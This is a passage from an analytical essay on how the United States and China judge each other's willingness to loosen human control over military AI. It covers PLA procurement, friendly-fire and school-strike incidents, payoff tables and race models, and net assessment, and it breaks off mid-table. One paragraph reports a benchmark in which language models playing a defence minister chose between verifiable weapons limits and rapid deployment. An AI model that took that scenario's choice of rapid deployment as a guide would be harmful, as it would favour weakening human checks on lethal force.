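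Bresnick found that the experts also worried about weak military standards and poor testing. Testing is part of oversight, so if the PLA tests its systems badly, it would have less oversight than the Pentagon even if it wanted just as much. The reason may not matter to an American sailor who encounters an unreliable Chinese drone. But the claim that rivals are less restrained is about what they choose, and experts' complaints about poor testing are hardly evidence that the PLA prefers it.

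### What the PLA has tried to buy

Spending is often better evidence of intentions than articles are. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese. Their report focuses on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

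Several requests were for tools to help officers make decisions, such as software to predict how international and domestic events would develop and aids to help operational-level commanders plan campaigns. Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The targeting requests did not focus on choosing the weapon or carrying out the attack, which are separate steps in American targeting doctrine. On this evidence, the PLA has mainly tried to automate the work that comes before a decision to fire.

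Some requests did imply more delegation. The PLA wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. No one can fly 80 drones individually, so software would have to make many of the smaller decisions. The PLA also asked for network defences that would act automatically when they found a vulnerability, which falls within Work's exception for cyber warfare. The Foreign Affairs article describes Chinese work on drone swarms that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. This description could fit anything from a swarm that attacks only with permission to one that nobody can recall.

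These documents do not include classified purchases, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. Their report also mostly sets aside robots and autonomous vehicles, where machines that attack by themselves would be most likely to appear. Many of the projects were small and had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests prototypes. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the PLA adopted anything that came from the requests. Other scholars cannot easily check the work, because the requests are no longer online and the report omits citations to them.

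The idea that the PLA wants these systems to replace poor officers is mostly an interpretation of the purchases. The CSET report's summary says the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but its list of findings says only that this "may be" a particular interest. The requests it quotes are for better forecasts and faster planning, which any military would like. The Foreign Affairs article itself compares several Chinese projects with American ones, including the Pentagon's Replicator plan for thousands of cheap drones and its effort to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services.

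Lim accepts that Xi's turn to AI may be a wager that technology can offset the damage from purging his commanders. The timing alone does not establish this. Bresnick notes that Xi was already telling the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, years before the removals of 2026. Xi would probably have bought much of the AI software even without the purges.

Replacing officers whom the Party distrusts also poses a practical problem. Lim explains that a decision-support system that draws on readiness reports, personnel records and logistics data gets much of its information from those same officers. If they exaggerate their units' readiness because they have watched their superiors disappear, the software will learn from the exaggerations. The commission itself warned against "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025. Lim found well over a hundred PLA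 Daily articles that discussed AI together with data integrity, but none that connected bad data to officers' fear of the purges.

This problem is much smaller for systems that work from cameras, radar or sonar. So if distrust of officers does push the Party toward machines, it would be safer to automate the detection of ships and submarines before the judgement of generals. The many Chinese requests for maritime sensing fit that expectation, but they fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that China wants to find American submarines.

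Chinese researchers have let software command freely only in a laboratory. CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* describes a program that stands in for the top human commander in simulated campaigns and gives orders without interference. The researchers built it because senior officers are too few and too busy to take part in many war games. That reason does not imply that anyone would trust the program with real troops.

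### How the United States looks from Beijing

Chinese officials say it is the Americans who are handing decisions to machines. On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about the use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He warned against letting AI influence war decisions too much and against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He added that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could become real. Work had cited the same film ten years earlier to express his concern about America's rivals.

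The ministry's English text makes a firmer promise than its Chinese text. In Chinese, Jiang says that humans should lead the military use of AI. The English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), written for foreign readers, opens with that promise. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) reports that a Chinese government white paper on arms control had already made the same commitment in November 2025. Still, anyone who relies on the English text alone will get a slightly stronger impression of Chinese restraint than the Chinese text gives.

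Jiang's evidence about the United States has the same weakness as American evidence about China. Heavy use of AI in a campaign does not show that machines chose or approved the targets. A demand that companies drop their restrictions removes one possible check, but it leaves in place whatever rules the Pentagon has for its own officers. The Chinese argument is stronger in one respect, because it draws on real wars, while Americans have to argue from Chinese plans, purchases and politics.

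Chinese specialists worry more about American ability than about American recklessness. Yuan reviews Chinese writing in which analysts fear that AI could help the United States find China's mobile missile launchers and submarines, destroy them with precise conventional weapons and use better missile defences against missiles fired by any that survive. This danger comes from machines that find and track targets well, so it would remain even if an American officer personally approved every strike.

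According to Yuan, the same analysts have little trust in AI for nuclear command and want humans at the centre of it. They worry that AI could make errors nobody can explain and leave leaders too little time to think. Yet Yuan calls Beijing's position ambivalent. Beijing recommends restraint but has declined to accept international declarations on military AI, and some analysts think it wants to keep as much freedom as possible to compete with the United States.

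Chinese writers also use the American lead as an argument for moving faster. Many of the experts Bresnick studied feared that the PLA was behind the US military, and PLA writers see AI as a chance to pass it, or "overtake on the curve". Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that a PLA Daily commentary on 23 April urged the PLA to speed up its use of AI, citing the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a turning point in AI-driven warfare. Six weeks earlier, China's defence ministry had condemned the American use of AI in that campaign.

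This is fairly good evidence that a rival's conduct influences what Chinese military writers recommend, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to recommend less human control. A military can adopt AI faster and still require an officer to approve each attack. In Lim's figures, the PLA Daily wrote steadily more about AI and also insisted more often on the commander's authority, so its public position on this point, at least, did not loosen as the competition grew.

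### If each side thinks the other is looser

Each government could sincerely believe that the other delegates more, because they are looking at different evidence. Americans look at China's authoritarian party, inexperienced officers and long procurement list, while Chinese observers look at what American forces have done in combat. Both could even be partly right. The United States might rely more on AI to propose targets today, but China might be more willing to let drones choose targets in a future war over Taiwan.

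Both countries could still loosen human control if each overestimates how much the other delegates. Suppose each lets machines make three out of every ten decisions in an attack but believes the other allows four. Both move to four to keep up. If the misperception persists, each now believes the other is at five, and both move again, even though neither is ever looser than the other and each wants only to match its rival. The process stops when one country corrects its belief or something else, such as commanders' reluctance to use unreliable weapons, holds it back.

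The example assumes that governments match what they believe a rival is doing. The Chinese evidence does not establish that, but it does show some of the suspicion that such matching would require. Yuan writes that distrust and fear that an opponent will use AI to gain an advantage will drive an arms race, even if nobody intends to strike first. He also says that the major nuclear powers are exploring AI for nuclear command and communications, assuming that the others are doing the same.

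Reassurance is difficult when each side has reasons to discount the other's words. An American can dismiss the PLA Daily as propaganda, and a Chinese officer who reads the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" can ask who decides what is appropriate. Public statements are also poor evidence of perceived risk asymmetry, because accusations are useful to governments whether or not they believe them. Jiang's statement helps China present itself as the responsible power at the United Nations, and a warning about China can help an American official get money for a new weapon.

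### Evidence that would show who is right

The most useful evidence would show how militaries set up and use their systems. For a decision-support system, this would include which rank must approve a target, how long that officer usually takes, how often the officer rejects the software's proposal, and what happens when nobody responds. A military whose system treats silence as permission delegates much more than one whose system cancels the attack, even if both say their officers are in charge.

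How China treats officers who disagree with the software would be especially revealing. If an officer who wrongly overrode its advice lost his career, while one who followed bad advice was safe, few officers would override it, even if the PLA Daily tells them they have final authority. Reports from exercises in which PLA commanders regularly rejected the software's plans, and were praised for it, would be good evidence that their authority is real.

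For weapons, analysts could look at what drones do in exercises after jamming cuts their links. If Chinese drones went on to search for new targets while comparable American ones returned home or attacked only targets that an operator had chosen, the American claim would be much stronger. The opposite result would support Jiang's view. PLA requests for software that selects weapons and carries out attacks would be stronger evidence than further requests for better sensors, and CSET may find some in its planned work on the requests for robots and autonomous vehicles.

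Some of this evidence is easier to get for the United States. The Pentagon publishes its main policy, and members of Congress, watchdogs and journalists can ask about it, though officials do not always answer. The PLA publishes less about its rules and has fought no recent war in which outsiders could watch it use AI. For now, any comparison is therefore between what American forces have done and what Chinese writers and buyers seem to want.

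## When looser human control gives a military advantage

The usual argument that a rival fights better by letting its machines decide more is about speed: a person needs seconds or minutes to look at a screen and approve a shot, a computer needs a fraction of a second, and whoever shoots first often wins. But the time saved by removing the person depends on what else has to happen before the force can shoot.

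### Where the person is the bottleneck

If a ship's radar detects an incoming missile at 30 kilometres and the missile is flying at Mach 6, the crew have about 15 seconds before it arrives. If they spend ten of those seconds checking the track and approving an interceptor, they use two-thirds of the available time, and removing that step could save the ship. By contrast, if an air force's analysts need six hours to find and identify a bunker and a commander then needs two minutes to approve bombing it, removing the commander's approval makes the whole process about half a percent faster.

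Requiring human approval can slow a drone swarm's attacks. If one operator needs 30 seconds to approve each attack, 80 attacks take 40 minutes, and the targets may have driven away by then. An army could train more operators, but each needs a working radio link, which jamming often cuts in Ukraine.

The advantage also depends on where the weapons are used. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepted that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but opposed them in close ground combat. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Human judgement failed in this case, but Ramos thinks that software which flagged contradictions in the reports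 might have changed the outcome. If so, he needed better information rather than the ability to fire faster.

In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, described a similar but larger shortage to Schogol (2026). His forces collected far more information than they could use because they had too few analysts and too little processing power. Software can ease that shortage without taking over the decision to strike.

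The 2026 war against Iran may be an example. Schogol cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that American forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. American commanders insist that people still make the final decisions. If so, the campaign reached this speed with human approval.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control once AI leaves people less time to intervene, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the danger as an officer reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". It suggests that approving every minor engagement may matter less than requiring explicit approval for severe or escalatory attacks. For example, a state could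 let its ships fire interceptors automatically but require explicit human approval for bombing.

Some arguments for taking more risk with military AI are arguments for adopting it faster. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Captains Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald argued that the United States should accept risk now because China implements new technology faster. Their evidence concerns China's access to data and its freedom from privacy concerns, not who approves an attack.

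Ross Coffman, a retired American general, was more direct. He told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans, and gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and automatically fires. The article offers no further evidence for this, and the example is a weak argument for looser control because such a weapon would have much the same faults as a landmine.

### What mistakes cost

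Automation carries risks even where speed matters most. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units killed three allied airmen in two incidents, which Scharre recounts in *Army of None*.

In March, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The crew received no identification signal from the aircraft, had very little time to decide, and fired, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, another unit's equipment showed what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired anyway and killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

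In the Tornado case a human approved the machine's mistake, so a rule requiring approval would have changed nothing. The crew needed an independent way to check the computer's output. The second case is a better argument against automatic firing, although even there the officer seems to have misunderstood what the order would do. Patriots also shot down Iraqi missiles in the same war, so switching them off could have led to more deaths. But there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky, and a setting that makes sense against a large salvo is much more dangerous when nearly everything overhead is friendly.

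The deadliest recent case involved software that proposes targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) states that a UN mission later reported 157 deaths and grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

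AI's part in the strike is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline gives AI as the only cause, but the article lists all four. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek.

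Nobody outside the inquiry can therefore say whether Maven introduced an error or repeated one from an out-of-date record. It is also unclear how closely anyone examined the recommendation before approving it.

If Petraeus is right, no weapon chose its own target at Minab. The failure was in the checks before approval, since Erfan writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. Because a school doesn't move, taking the time for another look at recent imagery would probably have set the campaign back very little, whereas a ship's crew facing a missile have no time to spare.

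Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A military can evidently respond to an accident with both more AI and more oversight. However, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, though the rise alone does not show that AI caused it.

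### A game between two states

A simple game shows how these gains and costs combine. Two states each decide whether to keep their oversight or cut it. If both make the same choice they are at military parity, which is worth 0. A state that cuts alone gains an advantage, G, and leaves the other with a disadvantage, −D. Cutting also costs c, the accidents a state expects, weighted by how much its leaders mind them. With G = 10, D = 50 and c = 20, a state's payoffs are:

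| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival cuts oversight |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps oversight | 0 | −D = −50 |
| State cuts oversight | G − c = −10 | −c = −20 |

A state gains by cutting human control if G exceeds c when its rival keeps control, or if D exceeds c when its rival cuts it. With these numbers, each state does best by copying the other. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both states keep control, or both cut it. Each is 20 points worse off if both cut control than if both keep it.

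The outcome then depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let p be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will cut human control. Keeping control is worth −pD on average, and cutting it is worth (1 − p)G − c. Cutting is therefore better when p is above (c − G)/(D − G), which here is 10/40, or 0.25. A government that puts the chance at 10 percent keeps control, but one that puts it at 30 percent cuts it, even though it would much prefer that both sides keep control.

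In this situation, a false belief about a rival can be harmful. The claim is right as a prediction, but as advice it is only as reliable as the estimate of p. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay on the race to build human-level AI, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a mistaken suspicion can come true.

If the rival minds accidents less, so that its c is 8, it gains by cutting human control whatever the first state does. The first state then cuts control too, because −20 is better than −50. Robert Work described this worry, and here the claim is correct both as a prediction and as advice. Yet even this rival ends up at −8, when it would have had 0 if both had kept control, so it would have some reason to accept an agreement that each side could verify.

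If G is 25 and c is 20 for both states, each cuts human oversight whatever the other does, and both end up at −20 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Officials might still justify the cut by pointing to the rival, but their state would have made it even if the rival had been certain to hold back, so the rival's attitude to machines doesn't explain the decision.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how language models behave in strategic games, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. The model plays a defence minister who must choose between accepting verifiable limits on the weapons and deploying them quickly. Grok 4.1 Fast chose quick deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. These results are little guide to how real ministers would act, and the scenario assumes payoffs that real governments would have to estimate.

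When c is 60, a state never cuts human oversight, because accidents would hurt it more than falling behind. A reckless rival still hurts the state, leaving it with a payoff of −50, but copying the rival would make things worse. The claim is therefore bad advice in this case, and it wrongly predicts the behavior of any government that has weighed these harms correctly.

Two loosely controlled forces might also be more dangerous together than either is alone, for instance if each side's machines misidentified the other's automatic reactions as an attack. If G is again 10, and the harm from cutting control is 20 for a state that cuts alone but 55 when its rival has cut too, the state now keeps control even against a rival that cuts, because −50 is better than −55. The rival's looser control is then a reason for caution, the opposite of the claim. This result depends on G being small. If G were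 25, each state would want to be the only one to cut and would hold back only if it expected the other to cut.

In every version, a state is better off if its rival keeps human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, suggesting that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their forces.

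The numbers in the game vary across uses of military AI. For a ship under missile attack, D is very large, and the crew will use the automatic mode whatever the enemy thinks about machines. For an attack on a fixed building, G and D are both close to zero, so even a modest risk of accidents is a good reason to keep the human check. The argument about rivals is strongest between these cases, perhaps for drones hunting vehicles, where the gains and costs may be close enough for a belief about the rival to determine whether to keep the check. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the case for an AI arms race centres on the assumption that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. In the game, this means assuming that G and D are large, which nobody can know without looking at the particular weapon.

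### Published models of risky races

Researchers have built more elaborate models, mostly about developing AI rather than who approves a shot. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

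If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and half of such races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do. If the two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. At full enmity, the two-team risk rises from a half to two-thirds if the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, because teams that know they are weak or closely matched cut safety the most.

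Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states competing for a decisive strategic advantage. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most capable version of a technology it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most capable version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster. A disaster harms both states equally, and each would rather lose the race than have one.

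In this model, more enmity never reduces the risk. The effect of a lead depends on the state that is behind, which waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. If enmity is high and its technology has a decent chance of working, it cuts corners, and the world becomes safer if it catches up. This partly supports the fear of a reckless rival, but the recklessness comes from the rival's position in the race and how much it dreads losing, so a democracy that had fallen behind would face the same temptation.

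Making a technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity between two states, both always deploy their most capable version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the lagging state can hold back, and above 20 percent the leading state can too. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the chance of an eventual disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that partial improvements might similarly lead governments to field autonomous weapons that they had held back. Outsiders might then attribute the change to pressure from a rival when better engineering had caused it.

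In two recent papers, competitors can watch and respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they do not race forever. If they learn this too slowly, each firm's racing can keep the other racing forever.

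Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop, which is close to how some American officials see China. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster even if both are rational. In one numerical example, where news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, this happens if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Above about 17 percent, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, and between those figures stopping and racing are both possible. It takes much stronger suspicion to make the firms race than it took to make the state in the two-state game cut, because the firms would lose all their future profits in a disaster.

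*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rival firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster appears only when the technology gets ahead of the research. The firms race if that risk is low, pace themselves if it is high, and might do either in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

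This is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* learn how strong everyone is and then make one choice, so they have no chance to reward restraint. Firms that can respond to each other, however, can slow down because each sees the other doing so.

Behaviour in the laboratory is somewhat consistent with these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their own taste for risk. However, they were playing a game and did not have to answer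 to generals, lawyers or voters.

### Which assumptions fit military AI

The older models' least realistic assumption is that the race has a finish line. A country that builds a better drone swarm this year doesn't win for good, because its rival can copy the swarm or find a defence. A country can also tighten its rules again after an accident, as Central Command did. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is closer to this because its firms keep competing and can change speed. However, the paper is about competition for profits and says only that the model might apply to the United States and China.

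Most of the models also assume that a disaster hurts both competitors. That assumption is reasonable for an accidental war but wrong for the Patriot incidents, in which one side killed its own airmen, and for Minab, where the victims were children in the country under attack. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which the harm falls mainly on the state that deploys the technology, and their main results held. They note that accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil while the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft during the Second World War. Militaries have evidently accepted very large losses of their own for speed. A government that cares little about foreign civilians might give little weight to a strike like Minab, and then c would be low however many people died.

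The trade-off between safety and performance is also weaker than the models assume, because an unreliable weapon may be ineffective as well as dangerous. The anti-ship Tomahawk, for example, could not distinguish a warship from a merchant ship. A military that skips testing such a weapon gets it sooner but may gain no advantage from it.

The results about hidden information fit military AI best, because outsiders can see so little of a rival's software. The rival's c is the hardest quantity to observe, and it determines whether the rival always cuts human oversight or would hold back if others did. It could be low because the rival's leaders don't mind accidents or because their machines have fewer of them, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

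## How net assessment judges a rival's tolerance for risk

Before a government copies a rival's looser control, it has to judge how much risk the rival accepts without seeing the rival's software. In 1973 the Pentagon set up the small Office of Net Assessment to make judgements of roughly this kind. A net assessment compares two rivals' military positions by weighing their forces, doctrine, institutions and decision-making habits together, over years.

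### How Andrew Marshall compared rivals

Andrew Marshall, who came from the RAND Corporation, directed the office from November 1973 to January 2015. The Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) describes the director's job as comparing the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities with those of other countries. Intelligence agencies study foreign forces and the armed services study their own, so someone has to combine their findings. An American planner who learns that China has 500 drones of a certain type still doesn't know much until he finds out how many of their radio links American jammers could cut.

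In a 1966 RAND paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall argued that counts of troops and weapons measure power poorly, because what a force can do depends on the war it has to fight. He also doubted that analysts could predict a state's forces by asking what one rational leader would buy, since large organisations with their own budgets and routines make many of the decisions. In *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (1972), he proposed treating the arms competition as a very long contest in which the United States should look for things it did relatively well and the Soviet Union did badly.

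Analysts began by choosing a balance, meaning one contest, such as NATO against the Warsaw Pact in central Europe. They then followed trends over a decade or more and looked for asymmetries, or differences in what the two sides wanted and how they were organised. Soviet air defence, for example, was a separate service with its own budget and bitter memories of the German attack in 1941. Marshall argued in the 1970s that if the United States kept its bombers, the Soviets would go on spending heavily to defend an enormous border and have less money for attack. He could infer this from the organisation's habits without knowing whether Soviet leaders were bold or timid.

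Marshall also wanted to know how the rival judged the balance. In a 1982 article on strategic forces, he said analysts should base a Soviet assessment on the wars that Soviet planners thought likely and on the Soviets' own measures of success. He warned against running the usual American calculations with slightly different assumptions and calling the result a Soviet assessment.

This also applies to delegation, because the PLA's view of what wins wars affects whether it sees any gain in removing a human. According to CSBA, Chinese theorists expect future wars to depend on a "cognitive space", where the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation makes better decisions. An American study that counted only the seconds saved per shot would miss the quality of decisions, which these writers care about most.

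Robert Work's plan to team humans with machines was partly an attempt to compete in Marshall's way. War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War* explained that the plan aimed to convince rivals that opposing the United States would not be worth it. Two uncertainties would affect the plan's success, according to the article: how much more research it needed, and how much risk the American military would accept in sending fallible people and brittle software to the front together. The article also warned that rivals might respond in kind. A net assessment has to estimate both sides' tolerance for risk, but officials who worry about less constrained competitors tend to treat their own side's as known.

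### Strategic culture

Some analysts explain a state's attitude to risk by its strategic culture, the lasting beliefs and habits that shape how its military and political elite think about force. Jack Snyder introduced the term in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a 1977 RAND report. American planners had been designing limited nuclear strikes in the hope that Soviet leaders would respond with similar restraint. Snyder thought the planners were imagining an opponent who reasoned like an American game theorist. Soviet officers had learned their profession in a different setting, and in their writings they showed little interest in bargaining through limited strikes. They preferred to limit damage to their country through their own military efforts rather than rely on the enemy's cooperation. Snyder thought this predisposition might influence Soviet leaders in a crisis, but he did not use it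 to predict what they would do.

One objection to cultural explanations is that they can fit any behaviour. An analyst can attribute a Chinese drone that waits for permission to the Communist Party's love of control, and one that doesn't wait to the Party's distrust of its officers. In *Thinking about Strategic Culture* (1995), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston made the general criticism that some scholars reasoned in a circle, including a state's behaviour in their definition of its culture and then using the culture to explain the behaviour. Snyder himself later urged analysts to try explanations based on a state's circumstances before turning to culture.

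Johnston's study of China's Ming dynasty, *Cultural Realism* (1995), shows how to test such a claim. He separated what Chinese strategic texts recommended from what Ming officials did about the Mongols. He found a Confucian language of restraint that had little effect on policy, and a more hard-headed set of beliefs that favoured attacking when the dynasty was strong. Ming officials did attack more when they had the means, as the rulers of many other states have done. Ming policy is no basis for inferring the PLA's rules for drones, but the study is a good reason not to treat the PLA Daily's many articles on the commander's authority as a description of the PLA's practice, or to assume that its actual practice must be reckless.

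A claim about culture is useful if the analyst says beforehand what would count against it. For instance, an analyst who claims that the Party will automate because it distrusts its officers could predict that the PLA will remove human approval sooner in units whose commanders it has purged than in comparable units whose commanders it trusts. If analysts found no such difference, they should drop the explanation.

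### Mirror imaging and the alien rival

Snyder was warning against mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons and values risk as one does oneself. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies misjudged the Soviet Union's tolerance for risk when they concluded that it was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They reasoned that this would require Moscow to accept far more risk than it had before. Less than four weeks later, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

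The analysts expected Soviet leaders to find the gamble as foolish as they did themselves, an error often called mirror imaging. But they had also relied on the Soviet record, as a student of strategic culture would advise. Even good knowledge of a rival's habits cannot rule out an unusual decision. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later defended it by arguing that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had misjudged the American response.

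With autonomous weapons, mirror imaging could make a rival seem more or less cautious than it is. An American officer who would hate to lose control of a drone may assume that Chinese officers feel the same, while an American engineer who thinks human approval makes a swarm too slow may assume that the PLA has already removed it. Even asking whether China keeps "a human in the loop" can be a mild form of mirror imaging, because Chinese planners may think less about who approves each shot than about which level of command sets the plan.

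The opposite mistake is to treat the rival as alien and reckless. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that governments tend to see other states as more centralised and deliberate than they are. If an American drone hits the wrong boat in an exercise, Pentagon officials will probably suspect a software fault, but they may suspect a policy of shooting first if a Chinese drone does the same. Someone who has just learned to avoid mirror imaging may be especially prone to this mistake. Team B, the outside panel that reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet aims in 1976, accused the agency of mirror imaging and produced a much more alarming estimate of its own.

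Analysts can check for both mistakes by applying the same inference to their own side. American observers sometimes treat China's purchases of software for controlling many drones as a sign that it will delegate more to machines. If they don't draw the same conclusion about the United States from the Pentagon's similar purchases, they need further evidence about China to justify the difference.

### The office after 2025

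On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned all its employees and cancelled related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon said the staff would move to "mission-critical roles" but did not specify which, according to The New York Times (2025).

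Former members of the office objected. In *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, Andrew Krepinevich wrote that it had only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, which is tiny for the Pentagon. He credited it with anticipating China's military challenge several decades ahead. Outsiders cannot tell how many of its other forecasts failed, because many of its products were highly classified. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times, wrote that some went to only one or two readers.

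Yang (2025) warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that closing the office would leave the Pentagon worse at analysing Chinese strategy and more likely to miscalculate. This is plausible, although American intelligence agencies still study the PLA. The Pentagon stood to lose a group that had the time to compare Chinese forces with American ones and no weapons programme of its own to defend in the budget.

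The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and it now has a smaller budget. In August 2026, the Department of Defense still listed the director's post as disestablished and listed no successor to James Baker, who left on the day of the memo. Both accounts can be true if a small office survives without a director who advises the secretary personally.

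If either version of the office has assessed American and Chinese military autonomy, the result is not public. The CSBA article by Ben Noon and Chris Bassler comes fairly close to a short net assessment of military AI because it compares how the two sides would use the technology. Noon and Bassler think American and Chinese efforts may end in parity, and suggest that mission command might then give the United States a small edge over the PLA's centralised command. But they acknowledge that the Chinese writings they rely on are not authoritative, and they compare styles of command, not the rules for releasing weapons. They also criticise the American military for keeping what it knows about the PLA secret, which makes official claims about China hard for outsiders to check.

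### A sketch for the United States and China

"Military AI" is too broad to be a balance in Marshall's sense, because planning software and missile defences raise different problems. A better choice would be uncrewed aircraft and vessels in the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, with both sides jamming each other's communications. Analysts could begin with trends since about 2015, when Work made his prediction, and look ahead to 2035.

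Geography may be the most important asymmetry, and on its own it might give the American military the stronger reason to let its drones act without contact. China would fight near its own coast, across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so it could place operators and radio relays fairly close to its drones. The United States would fight thousands of kilometres from home and depend more on satellites and other long links that China could attack. China might have an equally strong reason if American jamming worked well near the Chinese coast, or if Chinese drones had to hunt ships far out in the Pacific.

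The two militaries' institutions also differ in who might resist autonomous weapons. In a PLA unit, the commander shares authority with a political commissar, who represents the Party. A drone that picks its own targets bypasses both, so each may have a reason to resist it. In the United States, the obstacles are more likely to come from lawyers, testers and members of Congress. Analysts would need to find out which of these people can stop a weapon, and whether anyone promotes or punishes them for doing so.

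Some of the evidence is visible from outside, though all of it can mislead:

| Indicator | What outsiders might see | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Whether drones attack, circle or return after losing contact | Forces can use stricter settings in peacetime |
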